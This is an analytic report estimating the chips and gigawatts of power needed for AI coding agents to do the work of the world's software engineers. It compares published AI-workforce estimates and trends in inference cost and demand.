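The 14 gigawatts for the working values and the 15 gigawatts above are both based on 145 tokens per second per chip, so their closeness isn't independent confirmation. They differ slightly because one counts cooling and the equipment's expected draw, while the other counts only peak IT power.

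The MLPerf results are a better test because Nvidia measured them on running systems. They are for Kimi K3, which has nearly three times as many weights as Kimi K2.6. On GB300 racks, the result is about twice the estimate, which is reasonable for a larger model at a higher speed. On Vera Rubin racks, it is less than a fifth of the estimate. The test favours the newer rack, but an estimate based on 2025 racks will still be too high for work done on 2027 racks.

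Vartziotis and colleagues' estimate of 260 gigawatts is far higher than the others. Their engineer's requests were about twice as long as those assumed here, but even starting a fresh session for every task would reduce the total only to about 100 gigawatts at best. Most of what remains comes from their high assumptions about the KV cache, and the result implies chips far slower than those in current racks. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to work on current racks, though it might be realistic for the same work on older chips with a model that stores its cache inefficiently.

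### Checking with agent-hours

The other check counts agents instead of tokens. A 40-hour week is 24% of the 168 hours in a week, so an average of 7.1 million out of 30 million engineers are at work at any moment. If agents worked at human pace, 7.1 million of them running around the clock could replace all 30 million engineers. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, it would take 22 million agents.

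NVIDIA reports about 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 at 30 tokens per second. At that rate, 7.1 million agents would need 0.12 gigawatts and 22 million would need 0.36 gigawatts. The larger figure is less than a fortieth of the 15 gigawatts in the central case, although both figures are for agents used about as heavily as those at OpenAI.

The first step in explaining the gap is to estimate how much text these agents generate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* gives a median output of about 150 tokens per turn and a 95th percentile of about 2,000. If these lengths are also log-normal, the average is a little over 500 tokens, which takes 17 seconds to generate at 30 tokens per second. If running the tool and waiting for the first token add three seconds, each agent generates about 25 tokens per second overall. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays then come to 2.2 million tokens, and a chip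 serving 57.5 agents generates about 1,440 tokens per second.

Four differences account for the whole gap:

| Central token estimate | Agent-hours estimate | Factor |
|---|---|---:|
| All work done on working days | Work spread over seven days | 1.4 |
| Peak power of all IT equipment | Power drawn by the chips and their memory | 2.3 |
| 3 million tokens per engineer-day | 2.2 million | 1.3 |
| 145 tokens per second per chip | 1,440 | 9.9 |

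The last factor is mostly the effect of context length. Requests in AA-AgentPerf average 27,000 input tokens, and Epoch AI's calculation gives about 1,700 tokens per second per chip for requests of 25,000 tokens. The agent-hours method gives 1.6 gigawatts after adjusting for the other three differences, while the token method gives 1.3 gigawatts at 25,000 tokens. Epoch AI's speed is calculated for Kimi K2.6 without cache reuse, while AA-AgentPerf's is measured on the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro with reuse. These two differences affect speed in opposite ways, so the close agreement is partly luck. The agreement still makes a large error in the short-context column unlikely, but neither benchmark tests the long-context column as directly.

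The agent-hours method can also make slow agents seem to need less power than they do. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) gives 91,507 agents per megawatt when each agent runs at 20 tokens per second, 49% more than at 30. But a megawatt yields about 1.8 million tokens per second in total at either speed, so the same work takes about the same power.

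Older hardware needs far more power. NVIDIA gives about 2,600 agents per megawatt for the H200, so 22 million agents would need 8.5 gigawatts for the chips alone, even with short contexts.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the central case with 128,000-token requests, 15 gigawatts, and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range | IT power | Factor |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Tokens per engineer-day | 0.3 to 15 million | 1.5–77 GW | 50 |
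| Context length | 25,000 to 128,000 tokens | 1.3–15 GW | 12 |
| Model | Kimi K2.6, or one that costs four times as much to serve | 15–62 GW | 4 |
| Caching | From full reuse to none | 4.2–15 GW | 3.7 |
| Peak load | From an even seven-day load to twice the working-day average | 11–31 GW | 2.8 |
| Number of engineers | 20 to 50 million | 10–26 GW | 2.5 |
| Failed attempts | From none to half of all attempts | 15–31 GW | 2 |

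No recording of coding agents supports an average context length as short as 8,000 tokens. If the range began there, the factor for context length would be 40.

The calculation uses the running cost of Kimi K2.6, a model that would fail at much of an engineer's work. Epoch AI rates it about level with GPT-5 as of August 2025. A larger model able to do the whole job might cost four times as much to serve, though the increase per task would be smaller if it needed fewer tokens.

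Better caching could almost exactly offset the effect of using a larger model. Quilici and colleagues cite a test on DeepSeek V4 in which keeping caches in ordinary memory when they no longer fitted in HBM raised output by 82% compared with processing the text again. Anthropic keeps a cache for five minutes by default. Only about 10% of the pauses in Quilici and colleagues' sessions lasted longer than a minute, and they suspect most of those were waits for a human reply. Agents that replace people would wait for them less often, so their caches should expire less often, though long test runs would still cause some to expire.

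The power estimate assumes an even load over each working day. If all the world's agents worked during the same eight hours, the same work would need three times as many chips. Time zones make this impossible, and much of the work can wait in a queue, so a peak of twice the average is a cautious guess. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reduces quotas at peak hours and offers incentives for use at other times, which suggests that today's load is uneven. People cause much of that unevenness by starting agents when they arrive at work. Shifting the load changes the number of chips needed but hardly changes the electricity used, since a finished task takes about the same energy at any hour.

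Failed attempts are easy to count twice. The figures of 0.8 and 8 million tokens are per attempt, so they need a correction for failures. The central value doesn't, because it is based on OpenAI figures for total use, which already include failed attempts.

Multiplying these factors together would not give a valid range, because some inputs, such as model size and tokens per engineer-day, tend to move in opposite directions.

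### Plausible cases

The 0.3 gigawatts at the bottom of the range would be enough only if less than one agent writing full-time replaced each engineer, no attempts were repeated, and requests were a fifth as long as those in recorded sessions. Any one of these conditions might hold for simple work, but they would not all hold for the world's software, much of which is old and large. A believable low estimate is the 4 gigawatts that the same number of tokens needs with long requests, or 8 if half the attempts fail.

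Generating the 8 million tokens per engineer-day at 35 tokens per second takes 63 hours nonstop. OpenAI's heaviest users already run about that much agent work in a day, but they presumably get more than one engineer's work done. With long requests, this case needs 41 gigawatts, which is a believable high estimate for a model like Kimi K2.6.

At 25 million tokens, each engineer-day would take about 200 hours of writing, eight times OpenAI's average. The Apple limit behind this level is weak evidence, and the best argument for taking the level seriously is growth in use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling about every month, and three more months at that pace would make it eight times as high. But the researchers' own working hours did not grow eightfold, so most of that increase would be additional work or waste.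 The 129 gigawatts is therefore a poor estimate of the power needed to replace today's engineers.

The evidence best supports a range of 4 to 40 gigawatts of IT power, with a central estimate of 7 to 15 gigawatts. That is about 2 to 19 million chips of the GB200 and GB300 generation, with a central estimate of about 3 to 7 million. A frontier model that costs four times as much to serve, uses just as many tokens and benefits little from caching would raise the central estimate to between 30 and 60 gigawatts.

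## Published estimates and why they disagree

Forecasters usually do this calculation in the opposite direction, dividing the number of tokens a stock of chips can produce by the number one worker would need. Their answers range from tens of thousands of workers to billions. They disagree somewhat about the number of chips, but much more about how much computing it takes to match one person's day of work, for which the lowest and highest assumptions differ more than a thousandfold.

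### Workers by the speed of thought

*Counting AGIs* (2024), a project by Stewart Hunter and Taylor for a course on AI governance, estimates how many copies of an artificial general intelligence (AGI) its developer could run. It defines AGI as an AI that can do almost anything a human professional can do.

Three earlier estimates describe how large an AI workforce could be. Davidson started with GPT-4's training, which took about 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations over 115 days, so OpenAI must have had hardware capable of 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. GPT-4 needed roughly 10¹² operations to generate a token, so the same hardware could generate 3 million tokens per second. Davidson counted a person as 10 tokens per second, which gives 300,000 copies of GPT-4 working at human speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected perhaps 100 million human equivalents, assuming that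 better models would cost no more to run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Stewart Hunter and Taylor also assumed that the developer would run its AGI on the hardware that trained it, and then varied how much computing each copy needs. If generating a token takes no more computing than it did with GPT-4, the hardware for the training run they projected for 2026 could run 31 million copies. If each copy needs as much computing as a human brain, the same hardware could run 112,000. Their overall range was tens of thousands to hundreds of millions. The average of all their figures was 2.8 billion, but it fell to 61 million when they left out the ten highest and ten lowest.

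Another of their methods used a projection that a leading company would have 102 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Running a model a hundred times the size of GPT-4, these chips would generate 261 million tokens per second. The number of workers this represents depends on how many tokens per second are counted as one person's output. Stewart Hunter and Taylor tried rates from 1.16, the average typing speed, to 13.3, a generous figure for all of a person's thinking, speaking and writing. Over an eight-hour day, that is 33,000 to 384,000 tokens.

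At 3 million output tokens per engineer-day, the 2030 chips would do the work of 7.5 million engineers. At the human rates, with three eight-hour shifts a day, they would replace 59 to 675 million people.

*Counting AGIs* allows for a model's token being worth less than a person's, discounting it by a factor of 10 to 10,000. Coding agents now use about 20 times as many tokens in a day of work as a person could read in eight hours, so a factor near the low end would have been about right.

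A reader objected to counting only the hardware from one training run. The reader argued that a company whose AI could do any remote job would earn enough to outbid other customers for rented chips, until most of the world's computing power ran AGIs. Stewart Hunter and Taylor had argued that competition between AI companies, or security rules, would prevent this. Security rules might prevent it, but competition would not reduce the total computing power running AGIs, because the chips would run AGIs whichever company rented them.

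AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also counts workers by thinking speed. It projects that at the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 500 words per second, or 50 times human speed. That equals 50 million people thinking at once. At 3 million tokens per engineer-day, the same tokens would do the work of about 19 million engineers, though a superintelligent model would presumably need fewer.

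### Workers by the computing power of a brain

Another approach divides the available computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match a brain, given the right software. In 2025, Epoch AI applied this figure to OpenAI's hardware, which could do about 10²⁵ operations a day for users, and estimated that this was equivalent to around 100,000 workers.

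Those 100,000 brains would work day and night. In eight-hour days, they would do the work of about 350,000 people.

That workforce is small because the method assigns a lot of computing to each person. At Carlsmith's rate, a brain does 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations in eight hours. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the same computing would process 48 to 290 million tokens. The 3 million tokens are only an agent's output. In the sessions that Vartziotis and colleagues recorded, an agent that writes that many also processes about 40 million tokens of fresh input. The brain method therefore comes close to the computing that long coding sessions take, but this is a coincidence, because the number of operations a brain does has no bearing on how much text an agent has to read.

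The result also depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing speed. The reader who objected to *Counting AGIs* preferred 10¹⁴ operations per second, which would give ten times as many workers. Because the method counts only arithmetic, it misses improvements in memory and in the links between chips, and so would have missed much of the recent growth that Li found in capacity for agents.

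### OpenAI's workforce in 2025

Epoch AI's main estimate of OpenAI's daily tokens, from October 2025, combined two calculations and had a median of 19 trillion. The first was based on hardware. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 480,000 of them for inference, enough for 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens a day. The second was based on use, and came to 20 trillion tokens a day from about 4 billion ChatGPT messages at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for business customers' programs.

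Epoch AI then converted these tokens into workers, again in two ways:

- **By thought:** a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in a working day, so 19 trillion tokens equal 80 million workers.
- **By task:** GPT-5 used 0.8 to 8 million tokens on METR tasks that would fill a person's working day, so 19 trillion tokens equal 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined the two because the value of a token depends on the task. The result was a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

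The conversion by task is the better guide to software, but it assumes that every token takes the same amount of compute, however long the context, as Epoch AI acknowledges in a note. If a day of agent work takes 3 million output tokens and 40 million tokens of fresh input, 19 trillion tokens are enough for about 440,000 workers, close to the bottom of the interval.

The hardware count affects the estimate less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* derives a later figure of 1.7 million H100-equivalents from the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres. Using that figure would raise the estimate by about half, and some of the increase is growth in the last months of 2025.

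### Workers by cost

Milkweed, in *Compute as People*, compared costs instead of counting tokens. In METR's tests, models did work that took people 13 hours for about $80, or roughly $6 per hour of labour replaced. Amazon charged about twice that for an hour on an H100, so Milkweed concluded that half an hour on an H100 could replace an hour of expert labour, on tasks that models could already do. Nvidia's chips amounted to about 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so they could supply 8 million hours of labour every hour. Milkweed estimated that this was equivalent to about 1% of the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers (people who work mainly with information).

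Under this method, halving Amazon's price for an H100 would halve the estimated number of workers even though the chips would be just as fast, because $6 would buy twice as many hours. The comparison with knowledge workers also gives too low a figure, because chips can run through nights and weekends. Eight million hours of labour every hour is equivalent to 34 million full-time jobs, or about 3% of the total.

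Milkweed forecast that the cost of inference would fall at least tenfold a year, which would provide enough compute for 10% of knowledge workers in 2026 and 100% in 2027. The price forecast has held up. Elliot Stewart reports in the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief* that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years.

The potential workforce has grown more slowly. The GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could run Kimi K2.6 at long contexts for about 14 million workers, or 1.4% of a billion, if other knowledge work takes as many tokens as software. Epoch AI estimates that inference capacity grows 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the share would reach about 5% by the end of 2026, half of Milkweed's forecast. If workers used a frontier model that costs four times as much to serve, the share would be little more than 1%. We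 can infer little about customers who keep moving to better models from the price of a fixed level of performance.

01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) assumes this behaviour until 2028, with all efficiency gains going into better models and none into more workers. Each "digital employee" generates 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week, or 2.9 million tokens in an eight-hour day, which is almost the same as the central value for an engineer-day. The estimate for early 2026 was 6.8 million digital employees, equal to 0.7% of knowledge workers.

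That figure comes from 3.6 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200, in servers of eight that each support 15 employees. The calculation leaves out the compute needed to process input and assumes a peak of 375 tokens per second per chip, more than twice the working value for the much faster GB300 at long contexts. It also reserves capacity for every employee all week, though each works only 40 hours. If employees worked in shifts, the same servers could support up to 28 million of them.

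As a check, 01.me divided the AI industry's revenue of about $90 billion a year by the price of an employee's output tokens. At Claude Opus 4.6 prices, the revenue would pay for 5.2 million employees. But this leaves out the cost of input, and with the mix of tokens that Vartziotis and colleagues recorded, the same money would pay for only about 600,000. In a second check, it divided an assumed 10 gigawatts for inference by 650 watts per employee, which gave 15.4 million employees. Over an eight-hour day, 650 watts comes to 5.2 kilowatt-hours, about half the central value for an engineer-day.

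### From today's users to all engineers

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated demand for tokens as well as supply. In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, about 47% of developers said they used AI daily. That share of the world's 30 million engineers would be about 14 million people. If they all used AI at the rates implied by Epoch AI's figures for Meta and Apple, they would need 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens per second.

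Epoch AI compared this demand with the 0.5 to 20 billion tokens per second that the GB200 and GB300 racks could supply. The highest demand is eight times the supply with the longest contexts and a fifth of the supply with the shortest. Epoch AI considered a shortage likely, mainly because its measures of demand were growing about tenfold a year.

Both ends of the demand range are uncertain. The low end assumes that one in every 26 tokens at Meta was output. With the mix of input and output tokens that Vartziotis and colleagues recorded, the low end falls from 0.2 billion to 0.014 billion.

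The high end is far above present use. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all AI providers process around 5 billion input and output tokens per second. If one in nine of these is output, the ratio Epoch AI assumed for Google, they generate about 0.6 billion output tokens per second for all purposes.

At the central value, replacing all 30 million engineers would take about 1 billion tokens per second, which is within Epoch AI's range. But that range describes people who use AI heavily and still do much of the work themselves. It leaves out more than half of all engineers and does not measure how much work the tokens accomplish. Epoch AI also notes that nobody knows the size of the models behind today's use, so a token at Meta may take much more or much less computing than one from Kimi K2.6.

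### Agents on the chips built through 2027

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarise an Epoch AI study of how many agents future chips could run. The supply of HBM limits the production of AI chips, so the study used projected HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could make. It then multiplied the chips by the number of agents each could run at once, and converted the agents' running time into 40-hour weeks:

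**full-time workers = GB300-equivalents × agents per chip × 168 ÷ 40**

Elliot Stewart estimates about 30 to 170 million concurrent agents for the most capable models. The estimate for Claude Fable 5, one of these models, is 30 to 60 million. Running nonstop, the 30 to 170 million agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion employees. The choice of model therefore changes the estimated number of agents by a factor of 11 to 63.

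The DeepSeek figure probably depends on short contexts. In the AA-AgentPerf benchmark, a GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, with requests that averaged about 27,000 input tokens. If Li and Bye used a similar number of agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million chips. The working value for long contexts is 145 output tokens per second per chip. At 25 tokens per second per agent, each chip could run only about six agents. The same 33 million chips could then run around 190 million agents, little more than the top of the range for frontier models.

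Li and Bye count one hour of an agent's running time as one hour of human work, though they note that agents can work much faster than people and that the quality of their work varies. For software, this method probably overstates how many people the agents could replace. At OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, the frontier agents would replace 45 to 230 million people instead of 140 to 700 million. The total also assumes that all chips run agents rather than train models.

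Even so, these figures are far above the 12.5 million digital employees that 01.me forecast for 2027. Much of the difference comes from hardware: 01.me expected the equivalent of 11 million H200 chips, while the study's total appears to be about three times as many chips of a type that runs agents far better.

Li and Bye doubt that there will be enough work for all these agents. If only 20% of the compute served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Their revenue has been growing fivefold a year, and at that pace it would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Unless demand grows much faster, companies will have more agents than they can sell at current prices. Prices are unlikely to stay the same, however, so lower revenue need not mean idle chips. It is also uncertain whether enough data centres will be built to house the chips.

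### The estimates side by side

The last row gives the worked estimate for the world's software, which starts from the work and ends with the chips.

| Estimate | Date | Method | Result | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Counting AGIs* | 2024 | One developer's compute ÷ compute per worker | Tens of thousands to hundreds of millions of workers | Whether a worker is worth a stream of words or a brain |
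| Brain comparison | 2025 | OpenAI's operations per day ÷ a brain's | About 100,000 workers | A brain does 10¹⁵ operations per second |
| Epoch AI, digital workers | October 2025 | OpenAI's tokens per day ÷ tokens per working day | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) | 240,000 or 0.8–8 million tokens per day, at any context length |
| Milkweed | Undated; chip data for the end of 2024 | World's H100-equivalents ÷ half an H100-hour per hour of labour | 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026, 100% in 2027 | Falling prices bring more workers, not better models |
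| 01.me | March 2026 | World's inference chips × employees per chip | 6.8 million workers | Input is free, and employees do not share chips in shifts |
| Epoch AI, engineers' demand | May 2026 | Engineers who use AI daily × use at Meta or Apple | 0.2 to 4 billion output tokens per second | Two companies' figures represent all daily users |
| Li and Bye | October 2026 | Chips that HBM shipments allow × agents per chip | 140–700 million workers on the best models, 8 billion on a cheap one | An agent's hour equals a person's hour |
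| Worked estimate | December 2026 | Engineers × tokens per day ÷ tokens per chip | 3 to 7 million chips, or 7 to 15 GW, for 30 million engineers | 3 million output tokens per day, on a model like Kimi K2.6 |

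## How the requirement changes as models improve and use spreads

The estimate of 7 to 15 gigawatts is for today's software work, a model like Kimi K2.6 and the racks sold by the end of 2025. All of these are changing quickly. Three factors determine how the requirement changes with them:

**compute needed = work attempted × tokens per unit of work × compute per token**

Suppose a firm's agents do 100 engineer-days of work a day. A year later, better chips and a more efficient model let each chip generate tokens four times as fast. But the agents now take on harder tasks that use twice as many tokens per engineer-day, and the firm has found three times as much work for them.

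| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Engineer-days of work per day | 100 | 300 | × 3 |
| Output tokens per engineer-day | 3 million | 6 million | × 2 |
| Output tokens per second per chip | 145 | 580 | × 4 |
| Chips needed | 24 | 36 | × 1.5 |

The firm needs 50% more chips, even though each is four times as fast. If its tasks and amount of work had stayed the same, it would have needed only six chips.

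Most evidence on these factors consists of prices. A token's price also includes the seller's profit or loss, so it can fall even if producing the token takes as much computing as before.

### The cost of a fixed level of performance

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's study of the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. The study covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. It identifies the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates over the past three years, using any model, reasoning setting or token budget. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

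In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

The price of achieving a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins and doesn't reduce the number of chips needed.

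None of the five benchmarks tests coding. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve* uses two that do, WeirdML and Aider Polyglot. WeirdML consists of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and improves it after feedback. Llama 3.3 later matched GPT-4's score from June 2023 for 0.14 cents, down from about 60 cents. Across both benchmarks, the cost of a given score halved roughly every two months, which is about a 64-fold drop per year.

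Other studies also find that prices are falling, but at different rates. Epoch AI earlier found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5-fold to 10-fold a year.

The newest models continue the trend. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. In November, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's overall benchmark score at about 15% of the cost per task.

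If the computing needed fell as fast as prices, a 13-fold drop would lower the 7–15 gigawatt requirement to 0.5–1.2 gigawatts within a year. That is too optimistic for real software work. One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person's approval, whose cost probably falls much more slowly. Another pointed out that AI companies sell at a loss, so subsidies may account for some of the fall in prices. A company that wants agents to do an engineer's whole job will also want better performance than today's.

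### Prices across the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, examined the prices of all kinds of models, from the cheapest to the most expensive. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for text and code models, mostly from archived web pages, and estimated each model's capability from a set of 4,605 benchmark scores. A regression then separates changes in price from changes in quality:

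**log price = α + β × capability + month effect**

Here β measures how much more customers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects show how the price of a given capability changes over time.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), while the average posted price rose by about 7% a year. The whole decline therefore came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and customers who always moved to the newest model may have saved nothing per token.

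The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

A fall of 40% a year is far slower than Epoch AI's 13-fold (92%) fall. Zhu's index gives every listing similar weight, however few people use it, while Epoch AI tracks only the cheapest way to reach each score. Usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, suggest that weighting matters. For 56 models in 2025, the quality-adjusted price fell about sevenfold a year without weights, and it fell 21-fold when Zhu weighted each model by its share of tokens. Both figures have wide margins of error.

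Cheap tokens save little if a model needs many more of them, so the price per completed task is more useful than the price per token for counting chips. To estimate it, Zhu multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Two versions of the resulting index rise and one falls, but none of the changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. The estimate is weak mainly because Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months. In a November revision, Zhu withdrew the per-task result from the paper's first version.

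The per-task index does not contradict Epoch AI's result either, because it includes only 14 of the 87 models that had the lowest cost at some level of performance in Epoch AI's data.

### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked whether the cost of agents' work grows as fast as the length of the tasks they can do. If tasks become three times as long and cost three times as much, an engineer-day of work still takes the same number of tokens, but it takes more if cost grows faster than length.

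Ord used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. For each of several models, the chart shows how the length of task the model can complete increases with spending on tokens. Ord marked the point on each curve where the model's cost per hour of human work was lowest, and the point where a 10% increase in spending lengthened the tasks by only 1%.

GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and about $120 on two-hour tasks. The shorter task therefore cost roughly $10 and the longer one $240, about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. Models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour at both points Ord marked.

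As Ord acknowledges, the chart was not designed for this purpose. It covers only a few models, and METR let them use far more tokens than they needed in order to find their best possible performance. Some of the OpenAI prices also appear to be estimates.

A stronger reason not to extend the trend is that the cost per hour rises steeply when a model is close to its limit, but a task at one model's limit may be easy for the next. For tasks well within a model's limit, doubling the length should roughly double the cost. The $6 per hour of labour that Milkweed calculated from METR's tests supports this, because it comes from work that took people 13 hours. An engineer-day will therefore take many more tokens mainly when companies give agents the hardest work the agents can manage.

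### Spending inside OpenAI

In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued the tokens used by OpenAI's researchers at the prices customers pay and fitted growth rates to that value over time. The fits allow the growth rate to change on certain dates, so the monthly doubling applies only to the most recent period.

Two readings of OpenAI's chart give similar results over a longer period. Tunguz, an investor, puts the median researcher's daily use at $14 in late March and over $600 in mid-August, which implies that use doubled about every 26 days. Willison (2026) describes the line as reaching about $50 by April, which would imply a doubling about every 41 days. Willison also says that use levelled off at about $150 in June and early July before climbing to $600, and guesses that the climb began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6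 Astra.

*OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) reports that the median reached $2,400 a day in October, four times the August figure. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a figure of $23,000 a day for top researchers.

Agents' running time rose much less, from 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in August to 5.7 in October, a factor of 1.8. The value of the tokens used per hour of running time therefore roughly doubled. More expensive models, longer contexts or faster serving could each explain this. Part of the difference may also arise because the spending figures are medians and the running times are averages.

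If an engineer-day now needed 5.7 agent-workdays instead of about three, the estimate for the world would rise to between 13 and 28 gigawatts. But the researchers probably get more done than they did in August, so not all the additional running time should be counted as an increase in tokens per engineer-day. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46%, although researchers may also have become better at choosing what to delegate. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

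The median researcher's token use cannot keep doubling every month for long. Another year at that rate would bring it to nearly $10 million of tokens a day, but the world's capacity for running agents grew only 4.6-fold over the past year.

Use is also spreading to other kinds of work. OpenAI found that its researchers mostly used agents to write code in January, but by August they also used them heavily for technical help and for monitoring experiments. OpenAI also reports that outside the company, the number of individual Codex users who are not developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. These users compete with software engineers for chips, but their work does not belong in an estimate of the compute needed for software.

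### Why costs can fall while spending rises

These results are compatible because they hold different things fixed.

| Evidence | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Benchmark score | Cost falls 13-fold a year |
| Zhu, per token | Capability | Price falls about 40% a year |
| Zhu, per task | Capability and set of tests | Direction unknown |
| Ord | Little: both model and task length vary | Cost per hour rises with task length |
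| Emberson | Group of users | Spending doubles about every month |

A developer who kept giving agents the same tasks, and always used the cheapest model able to do them, might see the bill fall by 92% in a year. A second developer, buying from the same price lists, might move to each new frontier model at an unchanged price per token, give it tasks twice as long and run three times as many. The second developer's bill would rise sixfold.

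*The Price of Progress* found that a given level of performance became cheaper while, in the same data, the cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk, attributes much of this tension to reasoning models, which do better on many tasks when they reason for longer. Customers can therefore spend the savings on longer reasoning.

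The largest AI developers are also spending more on compute. Epoch AI estimates that this spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, although it includes training.

### Teams, repeated attempts and speed

Companies can also choose to use more compute for the same task. Whether a team of agents uses more than a single agent depends on how they divide the work. The session described earlier starts with 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each turn. A single agent that works for 100 turns reads 11.9 million input tokens. If four agents each do a quarter of the work in 25 turns, they read only 4.4 million, because their contexts stay short. But they process about 25% more fresh tokens, since each needs its own copy of the instructions.

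The saving disappears if the agents spend many turns explaining their work to one another. If all four attempt the whole task so that someone can pick the best result, they use four times as many tokens as one agent would.

Repeated attempts are worthwhile only if some of them succeed. *Cost-of-Pass* measures the expected cost of one correct solution, which is

**cost of a correct solution = cost per attempt ÷ success rate**

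An agent would need 4.3 attempts on average to finish a two-to-four-hour task at the 23% success rate that OpenAI measured in March, and 2.2 at October's 46%. Better models can halve the tokens per finished task without using fewer tokens per attempt. This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it underestimates the attempts needed if a model cannot solve some of the tasks at all.

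Retrying works poorly on tasks far beyond a model's time horizon. If the risk of failure is the same in every hour of work, a model that succeeds half the time on tasks at its horizon will succeed, on average, once in 16 attempts on tasks four times as long. If the risk declines as the agent gets further into a task, as METR's data may indicate, the model could succeed about once in five attempts.

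Running agents faster can be the most expensive choice. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* explains that a few years ago, people considered 10 tokens per second fast enough because they could not read any faster. Agents benefit from much higher speeds, but in the MLCommons tests of Vera Rubin, raising the speed for each user fivefold reduced the system's total output by a factor of 61. Companies will probably pay for higher speeds mainly when a person is waiting for the result.

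### How much more software people would buy

If software work becomes cheaper, people will buy more of it. Economists describe the strength of this response by the price elasticity of demand, e. If the price falls by a factor f, then

**quantity bought = previous quantity × fᵉ**

The effect on compute depends on why the price fell. If agents need a tenth of the compute for the same work and the price falls tenfold as a result, total compute changes by a factor of 10ᵉ ÷ 10. If the price falls tenfold because agents replace people who cost ten times as much, no saving in compute offsets the extra demand. The table applies both cases to the central estimate of 7 to 15 gigawatts.

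| Elasticity | Work bought | Power if agents need a tenth of the compute | Power if agents replace people at a tenth of the price |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | 2.2–4.7 GW | 22–47 GW |
| 1 | × 10 | 7–15 GW | 70–150 GW |
| 2 | × 100 | 70–150 GW | 700–1,500 GW |

When e is above 1, making agents more efficient increases the total compute they use, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* predicts that this will apply to AI, because much useful work, such as reading every scientific paper on a topic, only needs a good enough model applied many thousands of times.

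Economists have no agreed value of e for software work, and growth in AI spending is a poor way to estimate it. Li and Bye put AI companies' revenue growth at about fivefold a year. If the price fell 13-fold over the same year, customers bought 65 times as much, which would imply an elasticity of 1.6. With Zhu's 40% fall in price, the same revenue growth would imply an elasticity of about 4. Both values are probably too high, because customers also bought more as models gained new abilities and more people learned to use them.

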